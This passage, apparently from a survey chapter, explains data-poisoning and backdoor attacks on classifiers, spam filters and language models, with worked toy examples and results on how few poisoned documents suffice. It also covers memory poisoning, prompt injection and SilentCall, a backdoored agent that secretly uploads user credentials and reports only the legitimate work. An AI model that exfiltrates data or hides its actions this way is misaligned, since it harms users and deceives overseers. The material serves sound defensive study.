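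The evidence on backdoors is contradictory. Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, put a small patch on 5 per cent of the training images, all from the class the attacker wanted the model to output, and left the labels correct. Adversarial training raised the attack success rate (here, the share of patched test images that the model assigned to the attacker's class) from 64.1 to 99.9 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 3.9 to 65.4 per cent on ImageNet. Weng and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes a network ignore faint patterns and rely on conspicuous ones, such as the patch. The meta-review (2020) for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, recommends the narrower claim that such networks pick up triggers more readily when the triggers are consistent with the image's class.

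*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) reports the opposite result for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. At every share of poisoned data tested, a backdoor worked every time after ordinary training but at most 5 per cent of the time after adversarial training. As the poisoned share grew, the adversarially trained network's error rate on its own training data rose from 2 to 33 per cent, which suggests that the poisoned digits had false labels and that the network mostly failed to learn them.

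Differences in how the images are labelled may explain the disagreement. If a picture of a 7 carries a small mark and the label 0, the network can fit that label only by letting the mark override the digit, and adversarial training penalises this sensitivity to small changes. If the picture shows a 0, the mark and the digit both indicate the same label, so the network can fit it without the mark overriding the digit.

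Gao and colleagues offer another explanation, based on the trigger's shape. They found that the usual adversarial training, which limits the change to each pixel value, did badly against small patches on CIFAR-10. With a limit of 12/255, the patch still worked every time. A limit of 16/255 stopped it but reduced accuracy on clean images to about 70 per cent. A variant that shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their values cut the patch's success rate from 100 to 3.03 per cent, with clean accuracy at 84.21 per cent. Against a faint picture blended over the whole image, only the usual method worked. But the patched images had correct labels and the blended ones had false labels, so the effect of shape can't be separated from the effect of labels.

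A defender who doesn't know the trigger can combine the two methods. Averaged over seven attacks on CIFAR-10, Gao and colleagues' combination reduced the attacks' success rate from 97.24 to 2.44 per cent, but also reduced clean accuracy from 94.41 to 81.60 per cent. The journal version, *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Backdoor Attacks*, concludes more cautiously that training with common perturbations works only for certain trigger patterns.

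Adversarial training may also affect other defences. Weng and colleagues tried a repair that reconstructs a likely trigger from the finished model and trains the model to ignore it. For an elaborate watermark on CIFAR-10, this cut the attack's success rate from 92.7 to 1.2 per cent in an adversarially trained network, but only from 99.7 to 39.3 per cent in an ordinary one. But two methods of detecting poisoned examples before training found a smaller share of them when the network was adversarially trained. Both comparisons used false labels for the ordinary network and correct labels for the adversarially trained one, so the different attacks may account for part of the difference in results.

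In language models, the defender can run the adversarial search inside the network. Easley and Farquhar (2026), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, removed a backdoor that made a model write insecure code, without knowing its trigger. The defender first installs a toy backdoor that causes the same kind of behaviour. Training then alternates between two sets of layers. The early layers learn new internal representations of the toy trigger that still produce insecure code, and the middle layers learn to treat those representations like ordinary requests. The toy trigger's representations come to resemble those of the real trigger, so the defence works against both. After training, the model's code was as secure as that of a model without the backdoor. The defender must still guess what kind of harm the attacker intended.

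### Cases that are hard to classify

**Backdoors** involve both manipulated training and a later input that contains the trigger. A useful test is to show the trigger to a model trained without the poison. If that model behaves normally, the effect depends on the manipulated training, so the attack is a training-time attack. The trigger can be something the attacker never has to supply, like Hu and colleagues' file path. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes models that change their behaviour when a certain year appears in the system prompt, the standing instructions an application gives a model.

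*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports "natural backdoors", patterns that act as triggers in models that nobody has poisoned. Exploiting one is a test-time attack. Finding a working trigger therefore doesn't by itself show that anyone tampered with the training.

When **models keep learning after release**, a test-time attack can become a training-time one. Suppose the filter retrains every night and treats everything it let through as benign. The item rewritten to score 4.9 then joins the benign items and raises the threshold from 5 to about 5.36. The next day an item that scores 5.3 gets through, and the threshold rises again. Fewer than 30 such items, each just below the current threshold, will raise it above 7. Vassilev and colleagues describe a similar risk in systems that detect attacks on industrial plants. Operators often retrain these detectors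 on data from the running plant, so an attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining and make a later attack look normal.

**Retrieval databases and agent memories** can hold lasting changes outside the model. In retrieval-augmented generation, an application searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the model's input. Many agents also store notes for later sessions. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, describes an agent's behaviour as a probability

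*p*(*a* | *x*, *e*, *m*, *h*; θ),

where *a* is the agent's action, *x* the current conversation, *e* its surroundings (including retrieved documents), *m* its memory, and *h* the software around the model with its settings. An attacker can cause the same harmful action by changing θ or by changing *m*.

Suppose an attacker gets an assistant to store a note telling it to forward attachments whenever someone mentions a certain supplier. Weeks later, an ordinary email about that supplier triggers the instruction. The attack changes none of the model's parameters, though it resembles a backdoor and Matsuoka accepts "contextual backdoor" as a description. Rebuilding the memory from trustworthy records would remove the note, but replacing the model with a clean copy wouldn't. Poisoning a memory or a retrieval database is therefore a test-time attack, like tampering with embeddings used only for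 lookup, although it can last for months and harm everyone who shares the database. If the developer later trains on the stored notes, the same text can poison the model itself.

**Models that adapt at test time** adjust some of their parameters to the inputs they are processing, for example to cope with pictures from a new camera. Suppose the filter adapts by setting its threshold to the mean score of each batch. A batch with scores of 2, 3, 7 and 8 has a mean of 5, so the filter blocks the last two items. If an attacker adds an item that scores 20, the threshold rises to 8, and the item that scores 7 gets through even though the attacker hasn't changed it.

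The attacker chooses data knowing that the defender will adjust a parameter in response, so this is formally a bilevel problem. It makes sense to treat the adaptation as a short training run and the attack as a training-time attack. But if the filter resets its threshold after every batch, the damage ends as quickly as it does in most test-time attacks.

**Prompt injection** is a test-time attack because it leaves the model's parameters unchanged. An attacker places instructions in text that a language model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them instead of its user's instructions. Unlike a backdoor trigger, the text has to state what the model should do, because training hasn't already linked it to the harmful behaviour. Matsuoka notes that the effect normally ends when the system clears the conversation, unless something has copied the instructions into memory,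 a configuration file or another agent's input.

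## What attackers try to achieve, and how poisoned data does it

An attacker who can add or alter training examples may want to make the whole model fail, change its answer on one chosen input, or plant a hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on. Vassilev and colleagues call these availability, targeted and backdoor poisoning. The three attacks differ mainly in which inputs the finished model gets wrong.

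| Aim | Inputs affected | Does someone have to alter the later input? | Do ordinary accuracy tests show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degrade the model (availability) | Many or all | No | Usually |
| Change chosen answers (targeted) | One or a few, picked before training | No | Rarely |
| Implant a backdoor | Any input that contains the trigger | Yes, unless the trigger occurs by itself | Rarely |

*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a targeted attack meant to make a luggage scanner pass one particular suitcase. The attacker needs to know before training what the suitcase looks like. With a backdoor, any suitcase carrying the right sticker would pass, but someone has to put the sticker on.

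Researchers developed most of the methods below on spam filters and image classifiers between 2008 and 2020. The mechanisms still matter, but the success rates come from models far smaller than today's.

### Degrading the whole model

Label flipping, which means giving training examples the wrong labels, is the simplest way to degrade a model. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the model, but Vassilev and colleagues note that the attacker may have to mislabel a large share of the examples.

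One reason is that random flips in both directions tend to cancel out. In the filter from the previous section, the benign items scored 1, 2 and 3, the malicious items scored 7, 8 and 9, and the threshold was 5. If an attacker relabels the 7 as benign, the benign mean rises to 3.25, the malicious mean rises to 8.5 and the threshold moves to 5.875, so malicious items that score 5.5 now get through. But if the attacker also relabels the 3 as malicious, the means become 10/3 and 20/3 and the threshold returns to 5.

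The attacker's choice of which labels to flip also matters. Relabelling the 9 instead of the 7 would have moved the threshold only to 5.625. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) describes work by Xiao and Eckert, who searched for the set of flips that causes a classifier to make the most errors.

An attacker can do the same kind of damage without any false labels. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a filter with over 700,000 downloads. Their attacker sends emails that the victim correctly labels as spam and later uses to retrain the filter. SpamBayes gives each word a score:

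score = (share of spam containing the word) / (share of spam containing it + share of legitimate mail containing it).

It then adjusts the scores of rare words towards a preset value and combines the most telling scores into one for the whole message.

Suppose the word "invoice" appears in 50 of 5,000 legitimate emails and 10 of 5,000 spam emails. Its score is about 0.17, so it makes a message look legitimate. If the attacker sends 100 spam emails that contain the word, it appears in 110 of 5,100 spam emails and its score rises to about 0.68. The attack emails contain tens of thousands of ordinary words, and the scores of many of these words rise in the same way. Ordinary correspondence starts to look like spam, and the victim may switch the filter off.

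Nelson and colleagues tested this with 10,000 training messages, half of them spam. When the attack emails contained the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, controlling 1 per cent of the training messages was enough to make the filter misclassify 36 per cent of legitimate mail. Emails containing an English dictionary did less damage because they lacked slang and common misspellings. However, the attacker supplied much more than 1 per cent of the text, because the attack emails were so long. At 2 per cent of the messages, they contained 6.4 times as many words and other tokens as the whole original dataset.

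The same mechanism can also block a single email. A contractor who wants to block a rival's bid can send spam containing the rival's company name, products and employees. With 300 attack emails against an inbox of 5,000, an attacker who guessed 30 per cent of the words in the target email changed the filter's classification of 60 per cent of the 20 targets tested. Nelson and colleagues class this as an availability attack because it stops legitimate mail, but it belongs under targeted attacks in the table above.

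*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, published in 2012, describes a way to calculate the most damaging example to add to the training data. A support vector machine separates two classes with a boundary that leaves as wide a gap between them as possible, while tolerating some errors. Only the training examples at the edge of the gap, inside it or on the wrong side affect the boundary, so an added example has no effect unless it becomes one of these.

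The researchers copied a real example and gave the copy the wrong label. They then worked out how small changes to the copy would shift the trained boundary, and moved the copy in the direction that most increased the loss on a separate set of data. They retrained the model and repeated these steps until the loss stopped rising. Their method can solve the bilevel problem directly because the boundary responds smoothly to small changes in the data.

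They tested it on pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST, such as 7 and 1, with 100 training images. In the example runs, adding a single image raised the error rate from 2–5 per cent to 15–20 per cent. The starting image, a randomly chosen image with its label flipped, raised it much less. During the search, the lower part of a 7 labelled as a 1 straightened, making it look more like a 1.

These figures are close to a worst case. The attacker knew all the training data, results varied considerably between runs, and 100 images is very few for a model with 784 inputs. Still, the figures show that a carefully chosen example can do far more harm than a randomly mislabelled one.

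### Changing the answer on chosen inputs

An attacker who controls the labels can simply add the target to the training data with the wrong label. Most research on targeted poisoning therefore focuses on clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker controls the examples but not their labels. This restriction is realistic in malware detection, for example, where anyone can submit a file to a shared collection but antivirus programs supply the label.

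#### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how much one training example affects the model's answer on one test case. The formula by Halder and colleagues gave the shift in the parameters when a share *p* of the data is poisoned. Multiplying that shift by the gradient of the loss on the target, written ∇*L*(target), gives the effect on the target:

change in the target's loss ≈ −*p* ∇*L*(target) · *H*⁻¹*g*.

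In the rent model, falsifying 1 per cent of the copies lowered *w* from 3 to 2.98. This lowered the predicted rent of a flat with 5 rooms from 15 to 14.9, even though no such flat was in the training data. An attacker can use the formula to see which small changes to a training example would affect the target most, without retraining the model for each one.

*Security and Privacy Issues in Deep Learning* (2018) credits Koh and Liang with introducing targeted poisoning by this method in 2017. They attacked a network that told dogs from fish in ImageNet photographs, and retrained only its last layer on the poisoned data. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) reports that the attack succeeded 57 per cent of the time. The formula suits the last layer because, on its own, that layer is a simple model without misleading local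 minima, whereas a whole network is harder to predict this way.

#### Feature collision

Shafahi and colleagues attacked the same dog-and-fish classifier by a different route. Before a network gives its answer, it turns the image into a list of numbers called features, and the last layer draws a boundary between classes in the space of these features. Two images can look different to a person and still have nearly the same features. The attacker starts from a base image *b*, such as a dog, and looks for a poison image *x* that minimises

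‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*t*)‖² + β‖*x* − *b*‖²,

where *t* is the target, such as a particular fish, and *f* gives an image's features. The first term brings the poison close to the fish in feature space. The second keeps it looking like the dog, and β sets the balance.

The poison image looks like a dog, so an honest annotator labels it "dog". The old boundary would put the poison on the fish side, so retraining moves the boundary until the poison is on the dog side. The target fish has almost the same features as the poison, so it ends up on the dog side too.

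One poison image among 1,801 training images was enough for the attack to succeed in all 1,099 trials, each with a different target. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average, so an ordinary accuracy test would have shown almost no sign of the attack. But the conditions favoured the attacker, because the last layer had more weights (2,048) than there were training images and could therefore fit every image exactly, including the poison. The researchers warn that a perfect success rate isn't generally possible when only the last layer is retrained.

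The attack became much harder when the researchers retrained every layer of a small network on CIFAR-10. With a single poison, the boundary hardly moved. The early layers changed instead, so the poison's features moved back among those of its own class while the target stayed where it was. To prevent this separation, they used 50 different poisons and blended a faint copy of the target into each. This succeeded about 60 per cent of the time when the target was a bird and the poisons were dogs. Targets that were unusual for their class were easier to attack. *MetaPoison* (2020) confirms that the method fails without the blended copy, and presents another attack that moves the target across the boundary without making its features match those of the poisons.

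#### Gradient alignment

Geiping and colleagues worked with gradients instead of features. The attacker can't insert the target with the wrong label, but can look for correctly labelled examples that push the parameters in the same direction at each training step as the mislabelled target would.

True data can do this in the rent model. Suppose *w* is 3 and the target is a flat with 3 rooms and a real rent of 9, which the attacker wants the model to price at 6. A false record giving this flat's rent as 6 would have a gradient of 2 × (9 − 6) × 3 = 18. A true record of a cheap flat with 2 rooms and a rent of 4 has a gradient of 2 × (6 − 4) × 2 = 8. Both gradients are positive, so training on either record lowers *w*. An attacker who adds enough true records of cheap flats can therefore lower the target's predicted rent without adding a record of the target itself.

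A network has millions of parameters, so its gradients have directions and not just signs. Geiping and colleagues measured agreement with cosine similarity, which is 1 for gradients pointing the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Taking an already trained clean network, they made small changes to some training images to maximise

cos(∇*L*(target with the wrong label), Σ ∇*L*(poisons with their correct labels)).

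If the two gradients stay well enough aligned and the training steps are small enough, each step that reduces the training loss also makes the model more likely to give the attacker's answer. The attacker can align the gradients for only one set of parameters, while the victim's network starts from random parameters and passes through many other sets during training. In practice, enough of the alignment carried over. In the poisoned network the researchers tracked, the average similarity between the gradients stayed positive throughout training.

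Gradient alignment changed the label of a single target image 90 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10, when the attacker altered 1 per cent of the training images by up to 16 brightness steps per pixel and the victim trained an 18-layer network from scratch. Feature collision worked 1.25 per cent of the time under the same conditions. On ImageNet, gradient alignment succeeded 80 per cent of the time when the attacker altered 0.05 per cent of the images, or more than 500, by up to 8 steps per pixel.

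These success rates depend heavily on the set-up. On a shared CIFAR-10 benchmark with the same 1 per cent budget but changes limited to 8 steps, the rate was 45 per cent for the network design used to make the poisons and 8 per cent for a very different one. Making the poisons on several designs at once raised the lower rate to 35 per cent. In a test on Google's commercial Cloud AutoML service, which doesn't reveal what model it trains, the attacker's label was the top prediction in one of five runs and among the top five predictions in all of them.

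Targeted attacks can also cover groups of inputs. Vassilev and colleagues describe subpopulation attacks, which target every input that shares certain features. Larger groups require more poisoned examples.

### Implanting a backdoor

*BadNets*, published by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg in 2017, introduced the first backdoor poisoning attack, according to Vassilev and colleagues. The attacker adds a small patch to some training images and changes their labels to a chosen class. The network learns to associate the patch with that class, so it assigns any image with the patch to that class and classifies other images as usual.

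One extra parameter in the rent model shows why training does this. Suppose the model predicts

rent = *w* × rooms + *v* × *m*,

where *m* is 1 if the advertisement contains a certain odd phrase and 0 if it doesn't. The gradient with respect to *v* is 2 × (prediction − rent) × *m*. For every honest advertisement *m* is 0, so the gradient is 0 too, and honest data has no effect on *v*. Now the attacker adds flats with 3 rooms, the phrase and a false rent of 3. Full training ends at *w* = 3 and *v* = −6, which fits all the data perfectly. An ordinary flat with 3 rooms still gets a prediction of 9, but the same flat with the phrase gets 3.

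In this model, the result is the same whether the poisoned advertisements make up 10 per cent of the data or 0.1 per cent, though *v* takes longer to reach −6 with a smaller share. But false copies without the phrase move *w* less the rarer they are, because the honest copies pull it back. Real networks are more complicated and training may stop early, but the example shows that a backdoor can be strong even when the poison is rare, because the honest data gives no information about the part of the input that the backdoor uses.

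#### Backdoors with correct labels

In a clean-label backdoor attack, the attacker can add the trigger but can't change the label. If the marked flats have ordinary rents, *w* × rooms already predicts them correctly, so full training leaves *v* at 0. The attacker therefore has to put the phrase on examples that the rest of the model gets wrong. If the phrase appears only in advertisements for genuine bargains with 3 rooms and a rent of 7, *v* ends at −2, and adding the phrase to any flat's advertisement lowers the predicted rent.

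Vassilev and colleagues say that clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples but consider this kind of attacker more realistic. Success rates have varied widely between experiments. The patch used by Weng and colleagues worked on most CIFAR-10 test images after ordinary training. Geiping and colleagues used a stricter benchmark, on which two other clean-label backdoor attacks succeeded in at most 4 per cent of trials.

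#### From patches to natural triggers

A fixed patch in the same corner of every image is easy to add and fairly easy to look for. Later attacks, which Vassilev and colleagues survey, moved the trigger around the image, spread it over the whole image or made it depend on the image's content. Others used things that belong in the scene. Wenger and colleagues poisoned face recognition systems using sunglasses and earrings as triggers, and another attack used the reflections in photographs taken through glass. For text, researchers have built triggers from characters, words and whole sentences while trying to preserve the meaning. Attackers of Android malware detectors have taken triggers from pieces of harmless software.

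Natural triggers are harder to notice, and the attacker may not have to alter a digital input. Someone can wear sunglasses to a staffed security desk, where a printed patch would attract attention. But honest data may contain the same trigger. If the phrase in the rent model were "sea view", and half of the advertisements containing it were honest ones for flats with 3 rooms and a rent of 9, *v* would end at −3 instead of −6. Ordinary people would also set off the backdoor by accident, which could expose it. The file path in the attack by Hu and colleagues largely avoids both problems, because it is common on the targeted company's machines and presumably rare elsewhere.

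### Targeted poisoning of language models

Language models produce text instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes, so an attacker can try to control what they write. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that make a model mention something of the attacker's choice whenever it does a certain kind of task, such as naming a particular country whenever it writes a poem from a title. The researchers call this a targeted attack. It needs no special trigger, but it affects every request for the task, much as a backdoor affects every input with the trigger.

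They fine-tuned 12 openly available models, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 clean examples from 20 other tasks and 10 poisoned examples. Each poisoned example paired a request for the target task with an answer that included the chosen word. The dataset had no clean examples of the target task to counteract the poisoned ones. This resembles the position of *v* in the rent model, and a dataset with many clean poems might be harder to poison.

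An attack counted as successful on a request if the chosen word, or any word from the chosen category, appeared in the answer. For poems, the success rate averaged 38.8 per cent over all models and 16 versions of the attack. The paper's headline result, that 11 of the 12 models exceeded 70 per cent, uses only the most successful version for each model. An attacker who couldn't test versions first should expect a rate closer to the average. Two story-writing tasks had lower averages of 22.0 and 12.3 per cent, perhaps because their longer instructions left less room for additions.

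The poison may not have caused all of the counted mentions. Sun and colleagues report that the models never mentioned the chosen words on unrelated tasks before fine-tuning, but a poem can easily include an animal by chance. The count also left out some mentions, because their word matching missed variants such as "Guatemalan".

The models often learned a general rule instead of copying the examples. When the attacker wanted any year to appear, the 10 poisoned answers contained 7 different years, but the fine-tuned models produced 39 on average, 82 per cent of which had not been in the poisoned answers. The success rate was 77.9 per cent when each poisoned answer contained five years. The same approach worked only 12.7 per cent of the time for people's names, where the models mostly repeated the two or three names they had seen. A defender who searches the training data for the exact words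 in a suspicious output could therefore miss the examples that caused it.

The attack was weaker for longer texts. When each poisoned answer mentioned a fixed word once, the success rate fell from 33.7 per cent for texts of about 100 words to 11.4 per cent for texts of about 1,000 words. Model size made no consistent difference, although Sun and colleagues cite earlier work by Bowen and colleagues that found larger models more vulnerable.

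The attack's success depended heavily on how the victim trained the model. Most of the results come from LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training a small number of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. When the researchers fine-tuned all the parameters of three models instead, the average success rate fell from 43.1 to 4.7 per cent. They suggest that LoRA concentrates the poison's effect in fewer parameters, but the LoRA runs also used a learning rate ten times as high, which could explain some or all of the difference. The success rate also fell, from 38.6 to 17.7 per cent, when training included predicting the words of the request as well as the answer.

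Ordinary checks would probably have missed the poisoning. Scores on three standard tests changed by an average of 1 percentage point, and about half of the changes were improvements. The chosen words appeared in an average of 0.47 per cent of answers on unrelated tasks, and 6.6 per cent in the worst case. Someone who read a few dozen poems from a badly affected model would be much more likely to notice.

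Sun and colleagues also describe related work by Chaudhari and colleagues, who found in 2025 that a bias planted with as few as 25 poisoned examples could pass from one model to another trained on its outputs, and even grow stronger. In 2026, Chaudhari and colleagues reported that planted patterns of reasoning could carry over to unrelated subjects. If these results hold more widely, an attacker may not have to poison examples of the task they want to affect, or even the data of the model they want to reach.

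### When a backdoor looks like ordinary data

In the rent model, *v* ended at −6 because an attacker invented cheap flats with an odd phrase in their advertisements. The same records could be genuine. The phrase might be the name of a housing association that lets flats at a third of the market rent, in which case the model has learned something true and useful. The data and the trained parameters are identical in both cases, so no algorithm that examines only these can determine whether the flats were invented.

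Khaddaj and colleagues showed, as Vassilev and colleagues summarise it, that backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features of the data unless the defender makes further assumptions about the attack. For example, a patch that always appears with the label "cat" is as useful to the training algorithm for predicting that label as whiskers are.

The problem also occurs in practice. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report on a US intelligence community research programme to detect backdoored models. One complication was the natural backdoors mentioned in the previous section, which Reese and colleagues say blur the line between a flawed model and an attacked one. They trace these backdoors to misleading shortcuts in the training data, such as connecting cows with grassy backgrounds. They also found that some backdoor detection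 methods could help find and fix such flaws.

A developer who only wants a reliable model may not need to know where a bad shortcut came from. But the origin matters if the defence removes every feature that strongly predicts a label, because many of those features are legitimate. A classifier that can't use stripes, for example, will be worse at recognising zebras.

Khaddaj and colleagues get around their own result by assuming that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data, which lets them search for the training examples that carry it and remove them. The assumption is reasonable for a conspicuous patch that decides the label every time. It is less convincing for a trigger that works only some of the time, or for data in which a legitimate feature is stronger. With such data, the method might remove good examples and leave the poisoned ones.

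Information from outside the dataset can also settle the matter. In the rent example, a phone call to the housing association would do it.

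## How much poisoned data is needed, and whether its effect survives later training

In the rent model, invented flats with an odd phrase in their advertisements produced the same backdoor whether they made up 10 per cent of the data or 0.1 per cent. If large models behave similarly, the number of poisoned examples matters more to an attacker than their share of the data. The language model Olmo 3 was pretrained on 5.9 trillion tokens, and 0.1 per cent of that is 5.9 billion tokens, more than almost any attacker could publish, whereas one person could write a few hundred web pages.

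### A limit on the share of malicious examples

Early theory measured the attacker's power as a share. For many kinds of concept, Kearns and Li proved that no algorithm can guarantee an error rate of *e* unless the share β of malicious examples satisfies

β < *e* / (1 + *e*).

To guarantee an error rate of 5 per cent, the share must therefore stay below 0.05 / 1.05, or about 4.8 per cent.

A spam filter shows where the formula comes from. Suppose 5 in every 100 honest emails are copies of one newsletter, and the filter has to learn whether the newsletter is spam. An attacker adds 5 copies with the opposite label, so 5 of the 105 examples are malicious. The filter has equal evidence for both labels, and if it picks the wrong one, it misclassifies 5 per cent of honest mail. Collecting more data doesn't help, because every further 100 honest emails come with another 5 malicious ones.

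This result concerns guarantees against the worst possible attacker, so it doesn't establish how much poison a backdoor needs. A particular attack may fail even when the poisoned share is above the limit, and it may still succeed below the limit because the proof doesn't show that a neural network achieves the guarantee there.

The bound also applies to error on ordinary inputs, where a backdoor does almost no damage. If a trigger appears in one honest email in a million, getting all of those emails wrong adds only 0.0001 per cent to a filter's error. To rule out an error that small, the formula requires a malicious share below about one in a million. If the trigger never appears in honest mail, the backdoor adds nothing to the error, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

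### Why the number of examples can matter more

The rent model predicts *w* × rooms + *v* × *m*, where *m* is 1 if the advertisement contains the phrase. Suppose the honest data keeps *w* at 3, *v* starts at 0, and training uses one example per step with a learning rate of 0.01. For a poisoned flat with 3 rooms and a false rent of 3, the prediction is 9 + *v* and the gradient with respect to *v* is 2 × (6 + *v*). Each poisoned example therefore moves *v* by 2 per cent of its remaining distance from −6, and after *k* of them

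*v* = −6 × (1 − 0.98^*k*).

After 100 poisoned examples, *v* is about −5.2, and after 250 it is about −5.96. The number of honest examples doesn't appear in the formula, because their gradient with respect to *v* is 0. Halving the learning rate roughly doubles the number of poisoned examples the attacker needs.

In real networks, clean examples change many of the same parameters as poisoned ones, and no parameter is reserved for the trigger. Training on clean examples could therefore weaken a backdoor or stop it from forming, but experiments are needed to measure how much.

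### Experiments with 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch to test how much poisoned data an attack needs. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each size had about 20 training tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had recommended for using computing power efficiently. The two smaller sizes also had runs with half and with twice as much data. The researchers placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in the training data and trained every combination three times.

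The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues measured this effect by comparing the perplexity of the text each model wrote with and without the trigger. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a perplexity of 50 corresponds to choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

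The attack failed with 100 documents. With 250 it succeeded at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. By the end of training, perplexity had risen by more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 per cent of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 per cent for the 13-billion-parameter model.

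The backdoors also appeared at similar points in training, after the models had seen similar numbers of poisoned documents. This makes it less likely that the similar results at the end of training were a coincidence.

In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues tested whether poisoning could make a model switch from English to German after the trigger. They resumed training Pythia, an openly available model with 6.9 billion parameters, from halfway through its original training. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1 to 5 per cent, and the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The model needed more poisoned examples when many arrived in the same batch. The researchers suggest that this is because learning the behaviour takes a certain number of successive training steps, so some examples contribute little when they are packed into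 fewer steps.

They also gave the same poison to versions of Pythia from about a quarter of the way through training, halfway through and near the end. At the same learning rate, four fully poisoned batches were enough each time, which amounted to about 4,000 examples because each batch held 1,024 sequences. The number of examples an attacker needs may depend little on the amount of clean data but vary a lot with the behaviour and how the examples reach the model.

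#### The same pattern in fine-tuning

For fine-tuning, Souly and colleagues used a backdoor that made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, comply with harmful requests when they contained the trigger. Increasing the fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. The results fit the formula

attack success rate ≈ 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*k*),

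where *n* is the size of the dataset and *k* the number of poisoned examples. The success rate stays the same if 0.86^*k* × ln *n* stays the same. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples multiplies ln *n* by 5/3, and only three or four more poisoned examples make up for that. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same results, so this one is a poor guide outside the range they tested.

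GPT-3.5 Turbo behaved similarly when fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. It took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to make the model switch to German on more than 80 per cent of triggered questions, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Ninety examples are 9 per cent of the smallest dataset and 0.09 per cent of the largest.

The learning rate made a bigger difference than the clean data. On the dataset of 1,000 examples, cutting it to a sixteenth of its original value raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90. The order of the data also mattered. Poisoned examples at the end of Llama's fine-tuning had little effect if the learning rate had shrunk by then. When they came at the beginning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterward brought the attack's success rate close to zero.

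#### Decay under clean training

Backdoors planted during pretraining also weakened when Souly and colleagues continued training on clean data. In the version of Pythia that they poisoned near the end of its training, the backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, quickly at first and then more slowly. Over the same period, the model became better at ignoring phrases that merely resembled the trigger, so people were less likely to set off the backdoor by accident.

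Three mixtures of poisoned and clean data all produced backdoors with success rates near 100 per cent, but the backdoors faded at different speeds during later training. A test immediately after poisoning is therefore a poor guide to how long a backdoor will last. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps, and the researchers don't claim to know why.

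### A higher threshold for an agent

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) tested a more complicated behaviour. Its agent completes software tasks by issuing commands. Once the date in its instructions reaches a chosen year, the agent also uploads the user's credentials to the attacker, but its reply mentions only the legitimate work. The attacker in this scenario trains and publishes the model, and so can easily supply poisoned examples, but the experiments still show how many are needed to teach the model such a behaviour.

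The researchers fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times, varying the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted the backdoor as installed if the agent made the malicious upload on at least 90 per cent of triggered requests, with one attempt per request. The backdoor was never installed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half of the data, but installation became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples.

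Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that whether the backdoor installs depends on the number of poisoned examples, not on their share of the data. Their results partly support this, since a large share wasn't enough when the number was low. But they didn't test large numbers at small shares. Even 750 poisoned examples among 3,181 clean ones are 19 per cent of the data, and the amount of clean data varied only by a factor of four. The fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues, which varied dataset size by a factor of 100, are much better evidence that clean data offers little protection.

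There is also no sharp threshold for the amount of poisoned data needed. With 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples, four runs that differed only in the random elements of training had success rates of 23.1, 88.6, 99.6 and 99.7 per cent. Their final training losses were within 0.007 of each other, so a developer couldn't have told from the loss which runs had installed the backdoor.

Clean data did affect whether the backdoor stayed hidden. Of the 36 installed backdoors trained with at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 fired on at most 2 per cent of requests without the trigger. Only 7 of the 27 trained with more poisoned examples than clean ones fired that rarely. The attacker needs clean examples without the trigger to teach the model when to behave normally. In the rent model, if every advertisement contained the odd phrase, no one could tell from the data whether the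 phrase or the number of rooms explained the low rents.

The thresholds of 50 to 90, 250 and 750 examples come from different models, training methods, behaviours and definitions of success, so no single number applies to every attack. "Near-constant" means that, within one set-up, the number of poisoned examples needed barely changes as the clean data grows.

### Overall quality depends on the share

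An attacker who wants to make the whole model worse has a different problem, because clean data directly contradicts the poison. Halder and colleagues found that the relative increase in perplexity on clean text grew roughly as *p*^*a*, where *p* is the poisoned share and *a* depends on the model and the stage of training. They used larger shares than backdoor studies usually do and didn't measure whether any backdoor worked.

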